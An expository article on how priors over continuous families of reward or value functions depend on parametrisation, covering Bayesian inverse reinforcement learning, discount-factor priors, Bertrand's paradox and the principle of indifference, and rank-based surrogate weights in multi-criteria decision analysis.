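# Priors over continuous families of value functions and their dependence on parametrisation

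## What a prior over value functions does

A prior over value functions is a probability distribution over hypotheses about what someone values, set before seeing any evidence about that person. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising such a distribution. Its main use is in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) presents this approach as one way to carry out the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Someone has to choose the prior, which is difficult when the hypotheses form a continuum, because "equal weight to each" has no meaning until the hypotheses are labelled with numbers, and different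 labels yield different weights.

A *candidate value function* is one such hypothesis, a function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, "value function" means the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards, which can be called *expected return* to avoid confusion. A candidate that scores states, actions or texts is usually called a *reward function*.

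Suppose a travel assistant has to learn how much a traveller cares about speed as against price. It scores every train from 0 to 1 on speed and on cheapness, and considers the candidates

$$r_w(x) = w \cdot \text{speed}(x) + (1-w)\cdot \text{cheapness}(x).$$

Each $w$ between 0 and 1 gives one candidate, so the family is continuous. Labelling its members by numbers in this way is called a *parametrisation*. Practical families have more weights. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the reward of an action in a state as $w_1\phi_1 + \dots + w_k\phi_k$, where the features $\phi_i$ are known and the weights $w_i$ are unknown. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) had a robot learn to set a table, with one unknown weight for closeness to each item already there. They point out that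 a single best guess is risky, because a person who once puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. Another option is to drop the features and give each of $N$ states its own reward, which makes each candidate a point in $N$-dimensional space.

### From prior to action

Write $p(r)$ for the prior weight of a candidate $r$ and $D$ for the observed choices. The *likelihood* $p(D\mid r)$ is the probability of those choices if $r$ were what the person valued. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*:

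$$p(r\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write that the prior encodes a preference among reward functions and the likelihood encodes how compatible each one is with the behaviour.

The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. Most of this literature uses the *Boltzmann choice model*, in which a person picks option $a$ with probability

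$$P(a\mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta r(a')}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ stands for consistency. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option wins almost every time. In tasks with many steps, the expected return of an action, assuming the best possible play afterwards, takes the place of $r(a)$. With only two options the formula reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

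$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The traveller now chooses between two trains, one with speed 1 and cheapness 0, the other with speed 0 and cheapness 1. The reward difference is $2w-1$. We set $\beta=2$ and, for the moment, consider only three candidates. The traveller takes the fast train once, and two assistants with different priors update on that choice.

| Weight on speed, $w$ | Chance of taking the fast train | First assistant: prior → posterior | Second assistant: prior → posterior |
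|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.33 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.10 → 0.21 |

To choose its next train, each assistant needs only its posterior mean, because expected reward is linear in $w$ here. The first assistant, with a mean of 0.61, books the fast train, and the second, with a mean of 0.45, books the cheap one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved more generally that in sequential problems, the policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward.

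A second fast journey raises the second assistant's mean to 0.55, which ends the disagreement about tickets. Data can outweigh a prior in this way only where there are data. Bajgar and colleagues gave a learner five demonstrations of five steps each in 8×8 gridworlds, toy environments of 64 cells, so the demonstrations could cover at most 25 cells. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the truly optimal one gets 100. Under the learner's posterior, the truly optimal policy had an expected score of only 64, compared with 112 for a policy optimised for the posterior mean, and it averaged about −4 in the worst tenth of cases. The truly optimal policy scored low because it passes through cells that no demonstration visited, where the posterior still allows for negative rewards.

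### Densities, and the search for equal weight

Now $w$ can take any value from 0 to 1. Any single value has probability zero, so the prior is a *density*, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. A *flat prior* has constant density in the stated coordinates, here $p(w)=1$. After one fast journey, the posterior density is $2/(1+e^{-(4w-2)})$. It equals 1.76 at $w=1$, since a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The probability that speed matters more to the traveller than price is the area under this curve to the right of $w=0.5$, about 0.72.

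The probability of 0.72 belongs to a set of functions, so relabelling the functions doesn't change it. Take the ratio $t=w/(1-w)$ as the new label, running from 0 to infinity. The candidates that favour speed are now those with $t>1$, and their probability is still 0.72. The density, however, does change. At the candidate that weighs speed and price equally, the posterior density is 1 in the coordinate $w$ and 0.25 in the coordinate $t$. The conversion factor between the two densities is called the *Jacobian factor*. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) states its prior over rewards, but its algorithm explores expected returns because that takes far less computation, so it multiplies the density by a determinant. The paper reports that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to the samples in practice.

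The oldest rule for choosing a prior without evidence is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. It worked for the first assistant because there were only three candidates. The candidates in a continuous family can't be counted, so the usual substitute is a flat prior. But a prior that is flat in $w$ is not flat in $t$, and indifference alone gives no reason to prefer either parametrisation.

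If a reward can be any real number, a constant density has infinite total weight, however small the constant. Statisticians call this an *improper prior* and sometimes use it anyway, because the likelihood may fall off fast enough to make the posterior finite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether it does depends on the choices observed. Suppose the unknown is one reward difference and the person has chosen A once. The likelihood approaches 1 as the difference grows, so the area under it is infinite and there is no posterior. If the person has also chosen B once, the area is finite and the posterior exists. With a separate reward for every state, no number of demonstrations produces a posterior, because adding the same constant to all rewards never changes the likelihood. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*,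 rule out the constant prior for a related reason, because the rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour form an unbounded set and an average over them diverges.

Most authors therefore bound the rewards, and the bound is itself an assumption about people. If $\beta=1$ and the rewards of two options lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the rewards differ by at most 0.2, so nobody in this family picks the better option more than 55% of the time. If the range is widened to ±10 and the prior is still flat in the same coordinates, there is a 73% chance that the person picks the better option at least 95% of the time.

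### The 2007 proposal and its successors

Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, notably by Ng and Russell (2000), looked for a single reward function that explained an agent's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour seldom contains enough information to identify one, and gave a four-state example in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same actions. They proposed inferring a distribution over reward functions instead, using a Boltzmann likelihood and a choice of priors. When no other information was available, they treated the rewards of different states as independent and identically distributed, citing the principle of maximum entropy.

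For someone "completely agnostic" they suggested the uniform distribution between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ in each state, or the improper prior $P(R)=1$ for those unwilling to name a bound. Where most states have negligible reward they preferred a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior. Both peak at zero, the Laplacian more sharply and with heavier tails. For planning problems, in which most states are worth little and a few are goals, they offered a Beta distribution with density proportional to

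$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{r}{R_{max}}\left(1-\tfrac{r}{R_{max}}\right)}},$$

which piles up at both ends of the range. This fits its rationale only loosely. The curve is symmetric, so a high reward is exactly as probable as a low one, whereas the description calls for few high rewards.

Their experiments give some evidence of how much the choice of prior matters. In random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, with true rewards drawn from a Gaussian, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and yielded better policies, even though it used a uniform prior. The mismatch between the prior and the true distribution evidently did little harm there. In simulated adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, they tried an Ising prior, which is borrowed from the physics of magnets and couples neighbouring states. It recovered the rewards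 significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. It helped to build in knowledge of how rewards are related, which a prior that treats every state as independent cannot express.

The uniform prior also let Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm converges quickly, provided $R_{max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of states $N$ grows. They called this no real restriction, because one can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal policy. That is true of any given reward function, but shrinking the bound while holding the consistency constant fixed changes the posterior, because it amounts to assuming a more erratic demonstrator, as in the ±0.1 case above.

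An algorithm that is not described in Bayesian terms can still depend on a prior. Ramachandran and Amir showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the *MAP estimate*, the point of highest posterior density, under a Laplacian prior. Choi and Kim extended the result in 2011. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, most non-Bayesian algorithms of the time in effect search for the MAP reward, each with its own prior and measure of fit.

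Later papers have often adopted the uniform prior with little argument. Brown and colleagues did so in one sentence, noting that other priors could encode knowledge about the domain or the demonstrator. Their test worlds had 64 cells and 48 features. A uniform prior is only well defined there once the parameters are specified, because a flat prior over the 48 feature weights differs from a flat prior over 64 separate rewards.

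Much of the work since 2024 assumes Gaussians. The 2024 paper by Bajgar and colleagues uses independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 in its illustrative gridworld. It gives no reason for those numbers, though one of the true rewards is −30, three standard deviations from the mean. Their 2026 method also uses Gaussian priors, which let it calculate a key term of its training objective exactly in small environments. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, but the experimenters had generated those rewards from a Gaussian too, so the result supports the computation and not the choice of prior. For rewards that vary over a continuous space, some researchers use a Gaussian process, a distribution over whole functions in which a *kernel* sets how closely the values at two points move together. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for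 Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) lists the choice of kernel among the fundamental difficulties of such methods, because the posterior depends heavily on it.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) centres its Gaussian reward prior on zero because assuming no reward in poorly observed states is generally safer than positing incentives in places the agents never reach. This is a substantive judgement about unseen states. The paper uses a uniform prior for the degree of altruism so that the inference can explore the whole spectrum, which presupposes a scale for altruism on which the prior is uniform.

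Lazzati and Metelli criticise the uniform prior over rewards. They measure what share of the cube of rewards between −1 and 1 makes each policy optimal, and prove that in some environments two policies get different shares. A uniform prior over rewards can therefore make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Suppose a visitor entering a building can turn left into one room, or right into a corridor that leads to two more. Only the rooms carry reward, each drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, and walking does not reduce it. Each room is the best one with probability 1/3. A full policy specifies which way to turn at the entrance and which room to enter from the corridor, even if the visitor turns left. "Right, then the first room" is optimal with probability 1/3. "Left, and the first room if ever in the corridor" is optimal with probability only 1/6, because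 the left room must be the best and the first corridor room must be better than the second.

Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is a uniform prior over a different set, which bounds the expected return of optimal behaviour and the loss from departing from it, whereas the cube bounds the rewards themselves. This set gives all deterministic policies equal volume. They call the new prior a mathematical tool and do not claim that real experts' rewards follow it. The prior changes with the environment and the assumed model of choice, and policies that have equal weight in the environment where the demonstrations took place may have unequal weight in another.

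## Why equal weighting depends on the chosen coordinates

In the travel example, the densities in $w$ and in $t=w/(1-w)$ differed by a Jacobian factor of four at $w=0.5$, because any set of candidates must have the same probability whether they are labelled by $w$ or by $t$.

Let $\theta$ be a coordinate with density $p$, and let $\phi=f(\theta)$ be a second one with density $q$, where $f$ is smooth and strictly increasing. The candidates whose new label lies below $f(\theta)$ are exactly those whose old label lies below $\theta$, so

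$$\int_{-\infty}^{f(\theta)} q(u)\,du=\int_{-\infty}^{\theta} p(v)\,dv.$$

Differentiating both sides by $\theta$ gives $q(f(\theta))\,f'(\theta)=p(\theta)$, and therefore

$$q(\phi)=\frac{p(\theta)}{|f'(\theta)|}.$$

The absolute value keeps the density positive when $f$ is decreasing. Where $f$ stretches the line, the same probability covers a longer interval, so the density drops. For the travel assistant, $f'(w)=1/(1-w)^2$, which equals 4 at $w=0.5$. With several parameters, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces $f'$.

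If $p$ is a constant $c$, the new density is $c/|f'(\theta)|$, which is constant only if $f'$ is constant, that is, if $f(\theta)=a\theta+b$. A flat prior therefore stays flat under a change from miles to kilometres or from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not under a square, a reciprocal or a logarithm.

### An unknown discount factor

People differ in how much they care about the future. The standard way to represent this is a *discount factor* $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the worth of a reward once for every year of delay. A candidate value function then scores a sequence of yearly rewards as

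$$r_0+g\,r_1+g^2r_2+\dots$$

One unit a year forever, starting now, is worth $1+g+g^2+\dots=1/(1-g)$. This sum is the *horizon* $H$, which is 10 when $g=0.9$ and 50 when $g=0.98$.

Suppose a learner knows everything about a person's values except $g$, which could be anything from 0 to 0.99, so that $H$ lies between 1 and 100. How probable is it that $H$ exceeds 50? $H$ exceeds 50 exactly when the person would rather have one unit a year for ever than 50 units at once, so the question has a meaning that doesn't depend on any coordinates.

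If the prior is flat in $g$, the probability that $g$ exceeds 0.98 is $0.01/0.99$. If the prior is flat in $H$, the probability is $50/99$. Someone unsure even of the order of magnitude of $H$ might make the prior flat in $\log H$, which gives $\log 2/\log 100$.

| Flat coordinate | Density in $H$ proportional to | Median horizon | Probability that $H>50$ | The same, after learning that $H>10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
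| $g$ | $1/H^2$ | 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| $\log H$ | $1/H$ | 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| $H$ | constant | 50.5 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

A programmer who stores $g$, as most reinforcement learning code does, and a colleague who stores $H$ could both report that they assumed nothing. Their systems would differ by a factor of fifty on whether this person takes the long view. Nor do these three priors mark the limits of the disagreement. If $H^k$ is flat for some power $k$ other than zero, then

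$$P(H>50)=\frac{100^k-50^k}{100^k-1}.$$

Setting $k=-1$ reproduces the flat prior on $g$, because $g=1-1/H$ is linear in $1/H$. Setting $k=2$ gives a probability of 0.75, and choosing $k$ suitably can give any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The last column of the table shows the effect of one observation. Suppose the person turns down 10 units now in favour of one unit a year for ever and, for simplicity, that people never choose by mistake. The horizon must then exceed 10. The three answers move closer together, though the largest is still five times the smallest. With better evidence, such as knowing that $H$ lies between 50 and 55, the three priors give nearly the same probability that it exceeds 52.5 (0.48, 0.49 and 0.50), because any smooth map is nearly linear over a short enough interval. The choice of coordinates therefore matters mainly when the evidence leaves a wide range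 open.

Giving equal probability to each candidate in a finite list also depends on the choice of coordinate, because someone has to space the candidates. Suppose there are a hundred candidates, each with probability 1/100. If they are spaced at $g=0.00, 0.01,\dots,0.99$, only the last has a horizon above 50, so the probability of such a horizon is 0.01. If they are spaced at $H=1,2,\dots,100$, fifty have horizons above 50, and the probability is 0.50. Half the candidates in the first list have horizons below 2, compared with only one in the second. Making both lists about ten times finer changes the probabilities to 0.0101 and 0.505. A finer grid only brings the count closer to the flat density in the coordinate used to space the candidates.

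### Chords, cubes, wine and water

Philosophers and mathematicians met this problem long before anyone wanted a machine to learn values. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in the late 1880s. It concerns the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. (Bertrand asked about shorter chords, but later writers ask about longer ones.) Three apparently sound calculations give different answers.

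1. Fix one end of the chord and let the other fall anywhere on the circumference with equal probability. A third of the circumference produces a longer chord, so the answer is 1/3.
2. Let the distance from the centre of the circle to the chord's midpoint be flat between zero and the radius. The chord is longer if this distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
3. Let the midpoint fall anywhere in the disc, with equal areas equally probable. It must land in an inner disc of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

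All three calculations give a density over $d$, the midpoint's distance from the centre. For a circle of radius 1, the first makes $\arccos d$ uniformly distributed, the second $d$, and the third $d^2$. None of these is a linear function of another.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a simpler case in *Indifference* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. A flat prior on edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. Such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², and the maximum is 4 cm², so a flat prior on area gives the same event a probability of 1/4. A flat prior on volume, which runs up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8.

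Equal weighting can depend on the coordinates even when neither quantity is more natural than the other, as length might seem more natural than the quantities derived from it. In an example due to Richard von Mises, a glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. The ratio of water to wine has the same range, and neither ratio is simpler than the other. If the ratio of wine to water is uniformly distributed, the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water is $(2-\tfrac13)/(3-\tfrac13)=5/8$. If the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed instead, the same mixtures are those with a ratio of at least 1/2, and their probability is $(3-\tfrac12)/(3-\tfrac13)=15/16$.

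Bertrand concluded that his question was ill-posed, and that an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases does not specify a procedure. He would have confined the principle of indifference to finite sets. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, was more hopeful. He thought it would give valid answers even in geometry, if the alternatives were stated in a form to which it applies unambiguously. In the discount example, that means saying whether the alternatives are equal steps of $g$ or equal steps of $H$, either of which leads to a definite answer.

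Van Fraassen objects that this gives up the principle, which was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. If someone has already told us which quantity should have a flat distribution, the problem is definite without it. He also considers always giving a flat distribution to the logarithms of lengths, areas and volumes, since these quantities are positive and their units are arbitrary. This works for the cubes, provided the range excludes zero. For edges known to lie between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of an edge below 2 cm is 0.631, and the corresponding probability for area is the same. The rule fails for wine and water. In van Fraassen's version, the glass holds 10 cc, with at least 1 cc of each liquid. The probability that at least half of it is water is 0.267 if the logarithm of the proportion of water has a flat distribution, and 0.5 if the logarithm of the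 ratio of wine to water does. The rule gives consistent answers for quantities related by powers or reciprocals, but converting a ratio to a proportion also involves addition.

The discount factor $g=1-1/H$ fails in the same way because it combines a reciprocal with a subtraction. If $g$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.99, to avoid zero, a flat prior on $\log H$ gives a probability of 0.18 that the horizon exceeds 50, while a flat prior on $\log g$ gives 0.015.

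Van Fraassen goes further than Bertrand and concludes that neither the principle of indifference nor any other purely logical ground fixes a unique probability. He adds that even an unambiguous principle could not guarantee answers that match the frequencies found in nature. He does report one striking success, which concerns a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are both uniformly distributed, it crosses a line with probability $1/\pi$, about 0.32, and experiments agree. If the sine of the angle is uniformly distributed instead of the angle, the probability is 1/4. Symmetry favours the first answer, since the second changes when one rotates the lines, but van Fraassen still attributes the first answer's success to the good fortune that nature fits the model. Surveys of how people trade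 present against future benefits could similarly favour one prior over horizons, but this would be relying on evidence, which the principle of indifference was supposed to do without.

### Why the chord problem resists solution

Nicholas Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) explains what goes wrong. In a continuous set, indifference has to apply to subsets rather than single members. To give equally large subsets equal probability, someone must first supply a *measure*, an assignment of sizes to subsets. An interval of real numbers has an obvious measure, its length, but the set of chords does not. A chord is a set of points in the plane, not a point, so the plane's lengths and areas apply to chords only after someone has matched chords with points or numbers. There are infinitely many ways to do that, and Bertrand's three calculations each use a different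 one. Shackel's central distinction is between ways of referring to chords and ways of measuring sets of them.

The same is true of a family of candidate value functions. Its members are functions from sequences of rewards to scores. We can label these functions by $g$ or by $H$, but neither an interval's length in $g$ nor its length in $H$ is the size of a set of functions.

Shackel argues that there are only two ways to resolve Bertrand's paradox. One is to show that Bertrand's question combines several questions, each with its own answer. Louis Marinoff took this approach in 1994 and distinguished seven questions, according to how the chord is generated. Shackel replies that Bertrand asked about random choice in general, and that the principle of indifference is supposed to handle ignorance of the method of choice too. The other way is to show that the question has a single answer. The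 physicist Edwin Jaynes argued from symmetry that the answer is 1/2, but Shackel thinks he solved a narrower problem about straws tossed onto a circle.

Weighting the measures themselves equally still leaves the result dependent on which coordinates are listed. For the discount factor, averaging the three answers in the table gives 0.22, but adding $H^2$ to the list of coordinates raises the average to 0.35. If the list becomes continuous, equal weighting over it again depends on how it is parametrised. Shackel makes this argument for chords and concludes that it starts a regress.

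His argument for eliminating one of the three calculations is less convincing. He rejects the third because all diameters share a midpoint, so the whole continuum of diameters gets probability zero. But diameters also have probability zero under the other two calculations, because the second end of the chord would have to land exactly opposite the first in one, and the distance to the centre would have to be exactly zero in the other. Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's paradox revisited* (2013), objects that none of the three covers every possible chord, and he thinks this makes the paradox harder to solve.

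Shackel concluded in 2007 that Bertrand's paradox refutes the principle of indifference in its general form, at least if the probabilities of infinitely many separate events must add up in the usual way. In a book with the same title as his 2007 paper, *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024), he instead proposes restricting the principle's domain, based on a more general rule about knowledge. He describes this as a solution in Bertrand's spirit.

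Gyenis and Rédei draw a milder conclusion in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (2015). They identify equal weighting with the measure that a space's symmetries leave unchanged, as shifts along a line leave length unchanged. They read Bertrand as proving that relabelling the possibilities need not turn one such measure into another, and they deny that this undermines the principle of indifference. The discount example supports their mathematical point, since each flat prior is a valid probability distribution and a contradiction arises only if someone claims that two of them express the same state of ignorance, but a learner still has to choose one to start from.

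### Restricted forms of the principle

Later defenders of the principle usually make a weaker claim than the one its critics attack. Gallow's *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (2022) distinguishes two claims. The weaker claim, which Gallow attributes to Keynes and the philosopher Roger White, is that people should give equal credence to propositions for which their evidence is symmetric. The stronger claim adds that, without evidence, every possibility is symmetric with every other.

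White's defence depends on that gap, and the discount example can show how it works. Consider three statements about a person's horizon:

- A: it is between 37.5 and 50.
- B: it is between 50 and 75.
- C: it is between 25 and 50.

A and B cover equally long intervals of $g$, and B and C cover equally long intervals of $H$. Someone with no information might say that the evidence is symmetric between A and B and between B and C. If evidential symmetry is transitive, it also holds between A and C. But A implies C, and C could be true without A, so there must be more reason to believe C than A. White concludes that at least one of the two original symmetries does not hold. The principle applies only when the evidence is symmetric, so this case does not refute it.

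White's argument shows that at least one of the two symmetries is false but not which one, so it does not help a programmer who has to choose between $g$ and $H$. Novack raises a related objection in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010). If one of the symmetries fails, then a person who knows nothing about the matter still has more reason to believe one statement than another, and it is hard to see what that reason could be. Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails.

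Novack also wants to save the principle, but he keeps both symmetries and denies that such symmetries are transitive. A witness matching colour swatches to a getaway car may have no more reason to pick one swatch than the next, because neighbouring swatches look the same, yet have good reason to pick the first over the thousandth. This example alone doesn't settle the discount case, because horizons of 25 and 75 years are easy to tell apart. Novack's second example doesn't depend on small differences. A stranger is thinking of two statements, P and Q, and reveals only that they can't both be true and that both might be false. It seems reasonable to lean neither way on either statement. If that meant giving each a probability of 1/2, the probability that both are false would have to be zero.

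Novack accepts that we must give up ordinary degrees of belief. His version of the principle forbids favouring one statement over another without more reason to believe it, and doesn't require assigning numbers. Someone who only wants to describe ignorance can accept this, but a Bayesian learner can't, because applying Bayes' theorem requires probabilities for A, B and C, and no probability distribution makes them all equal unless it gives zero probability to horizons between 25 and 37.5. A less drastic reply, *imprecise probability*, uses a set of priors, so the probability of a horizon above 50 becomes a range, such as 0.01 to 0.51.

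Michael Huemer's 2009 proposal does pick out a coordinate, because it applies the principle to whichever variable explains the others. If the cube factory cuts its iron to a chosen edge length, length explains volume, and the prior should be flat over length. If it pours a chosen amount of metal into an expanding mould, the prior should be flat over volume. For the discount factor, the answer depends on why the person discounts. If they feel each further year of delay as a fixed proportional loss, $g$ is basic, and the probability of a long horizon is 0.01. If they think in terms of a working life or their children's lifetimes, and their yearly weights merely reflect that, $H$ is basic, and the probability is 0.51. This is an improvement, because psychologists could in principle find out which description fits. Until they do, the learner needs a prior over explanations, and if it assigns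 the two equal probability, the probability of a long horizon is 0.26. The wine and water case remains difficult, since whoever filled the glass presumably poured two amounts, and neither ratio explains the other.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, defends equal weighting on practical grounds. He assumes a finite list of basic possibilities, the finest distinctions that a given agent can express, because applying the principle to infinite lists is so controversial. Under his strongest version of the principle, an agent should give all basic possibilities equal credence whenever its evidence allows this. He derives a loss proportional to minus the logarithm of the credence in the truth from four conditions, including that there is no loss from fully believing a truth and that the loss grows as credence in the truth falls. With a hundred possibilities and equal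 credences, the loss on the basic possibilities is proportional to $\log 100$ whichever of them is true. Equal weighting limits the worst-case loss, because any other distribution gives at least one possibility less than 1/100 and risks a larger loss if that one is true.

Williamson acknowledges that the principle goes well beyond the evidence. He therefore prefers the practical argument, because he thinks accuracy alone could at most require an agent to conform to its evidence. The practical argument is strong for a learner that must act on some prior, once the list is fixed. But an agent that can express only the hundred values of $g$ from the earlier grid minimises its worst-case loss by giving a long horizon a probability of 0.01, while one that can express only whole-number horizons does so by giving it 0.50. Both apply Williamson's rule correctly, and they differ because they were given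 different lists.

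## Uncertain weights on several criteria

Decision analysts have put flat priors on value functions since the 1990s, and they have measured how much the choice of coordinates changes people's decisions. Their usual model scores every option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with 0 for the worst option available and 100 for the best, and adds the scores up:

$$V(a)=w_1v_1(a)+\dots+w_nv_n(a).$$

The weight $w_i$ measures how much the person cares about going from worst to best on criterion $i$. Each set of weights defines a candidate value function, like the travel assistant's mixtures of speed and cheapness. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so analysts make them sum to 1.

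People find exact weights hard to state, and the numbers they give depend heavily on how the analyst asks. Many analysts therefore ask only for a ranking of the criteria and convert it into numerical *surrogate weights*. They can do this by averaging over all the weights that fit the ranking, which requires a prior, usually a flat one.

### Two criteria

Suppose the traveller says only that speed matters more than price. The assistant must choose between a fast, expensive train, which scores 1 on speed and 0 on cheapness, and a middling train, which scores 0.72 on both. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on cheapness, the fast train is worth $w$ and the middling train 0.72. As in the earlier choice of trains, the choice depends only on the mean of $w$.

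One assistant stores $w$ itself. The ranking restricts $w$ to the interval from 0.5 to 1, and a flat prior there has a mean of 0.75, so this assistant books the fast train. Another stores the importance of price as a fraction of the importance of speed, $s=(1-w)/w$, which the ranking restricts to the interval from 0 to 1. Since $w=1/(1+s)$, a flat prior on $s$ gives

$$E[w]=\int_0^1\frac{ds}{1+s}=\ln 2\approx 0.693,$$

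and this assistant books the middling train. By the change-of-variables rule, its density in $w$ is $1/w^2$, which is four times as high at $w=0.5$ as at $w=1$.

The assistants also disagree about which train is probably better. The first gives the fast train a 56% chance of being the traveller's true favourite, and the second gives it 39%. In this example, each assistant expects the other's choice to be only about 0.03 worse on a scale from 0 to 1. They choose differently only when the middling train scores between 0.693 and 0.75. A third assistant might store how many times more speed matters than price. This ratio would need an upper limit, and with a limit of ten the assistant's mean weight on speed would be 0.81.

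### Averaging over a ranking of many criteria

With $n$ criteria, the weights that fit a ranking satisfy $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge 0$ and sum to 1. To average over them with a flat prior, set $w_{n+1}=0$ and define

$$u_j=j\,(w_j-w_{j+1}).$$

The ranking makes every $u_j$ at least zero, and the $u_j$ add up to $w_1+\dots+w_n=1$. The change from $w$ to $u$ is linear, so the prior stays flat. In the new coordinates nothing distinguishes one $u_j$ from another, so each has a mean of $1/n$. Adding the gaps back together gives $w_i=\sum_{j=i}^n u_j/j$, and therefore

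$$E[w_i]=\frac1n\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac1j.$$

These are the *rank order centroid* weights, which Barron proposed in 1992. For three criteria, they are $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13)/3=0.611$, $(\tfrac12+\tfrac13)/3=0.278$ and $\tfrac13/3=0.111$. In *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, Danielson (2023) describes this average as a neutral compromise that favours no corner of the set of possible weights, which is true of the weights but not of their ratios.

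Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight Approximations in Multi-attribute Decision Models*, noticed that the formula suits *point allocation*, in which a person divides 100 points among the criteria, so the weights have a fixed sum from the start. In *direct rating*, the person gives the most important criterion 100 points and rates the others against it, and the analyst then divides each rating by the total. Roberts and Goodwin put the flat prior on the ratings before this division. The resulting average weights, called *rank order distribution* weights, are 0.523, 0.324 and 0.153 for three criteria.

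Both priors cover the same weights, but their densities differ. Ratings in the same proportions give the same weights when divided by their sum, and more such ratings fit below the limit of 100 when no single criterion dominates. The flat prior on ratings therefore has a higher density at those weights. Relative to the flat prior on weights, its density is proportional to $1/w_1^n$, where $w_1$ is the largest weight and $n$ is the number of criteria. With ten criteria, the density is 1,024 times higher when the largest weight is 0.2 than when it is 0.4.

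Direct rating doesn't fully determine the coordinates either. Roberts and Goodwin also describe a version in which the person starts with the least important criterion and judges how much more important each one is than the one before. This suggests a flat prior on the ratios between neighbouring weights. For three criteria, the average weights would be 0.614, 0.262 and 0.124, which are closer to the centroid weights than to Roberts and Goodwin's.

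Other formulas use simple arithmetic on the ranks. For three criteria, *rank sum* weights fall in equal steps, in the proportions 3:2:1, and *rank reciprocal* weights are in the proportions $1:\tfrac12:\tfrac13$. *Sum reciprocal* weights combine the two.

| Weights for three criteria | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank order centroid (flat on weights) | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Flat on ratios of neighbouring weights | 0.614 | 0.262 | 0.124 |
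| Rank order distribution (flat on ratings) | 0.523 | 0.324 | 0.153 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Roberts and Goodwin found that rank order distribution weights approach rank sum weights as the number of criteria grows. This is because the total of many ratings is nearly constant, and uniformly drawn ratings, once sorted, are evenly spaced on average. Centroid weights remain much steeper. With ten criteria, the largest centroid weight is 29 times the smallest, compared with about 11 times for rank order distribution weights.

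### Simulated decision-makers

Nobody can observe a person's true weights, so researchers have tested these formulas on simulated weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared centroid, rank sum and rank reciprocal weights and found the centroid weights the most accurate. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) describes the procedure. The computer draws a set of "true" weights at random, keeps only their order and converts that order into surrogate weights. It then generates options with random scores and checks whether the surrogate and true weights give the same best option. The *hit rate* is the share of trials in which they do. Barron and Barrett drew the true weights from a flat distribution over all weights that sum to 1.

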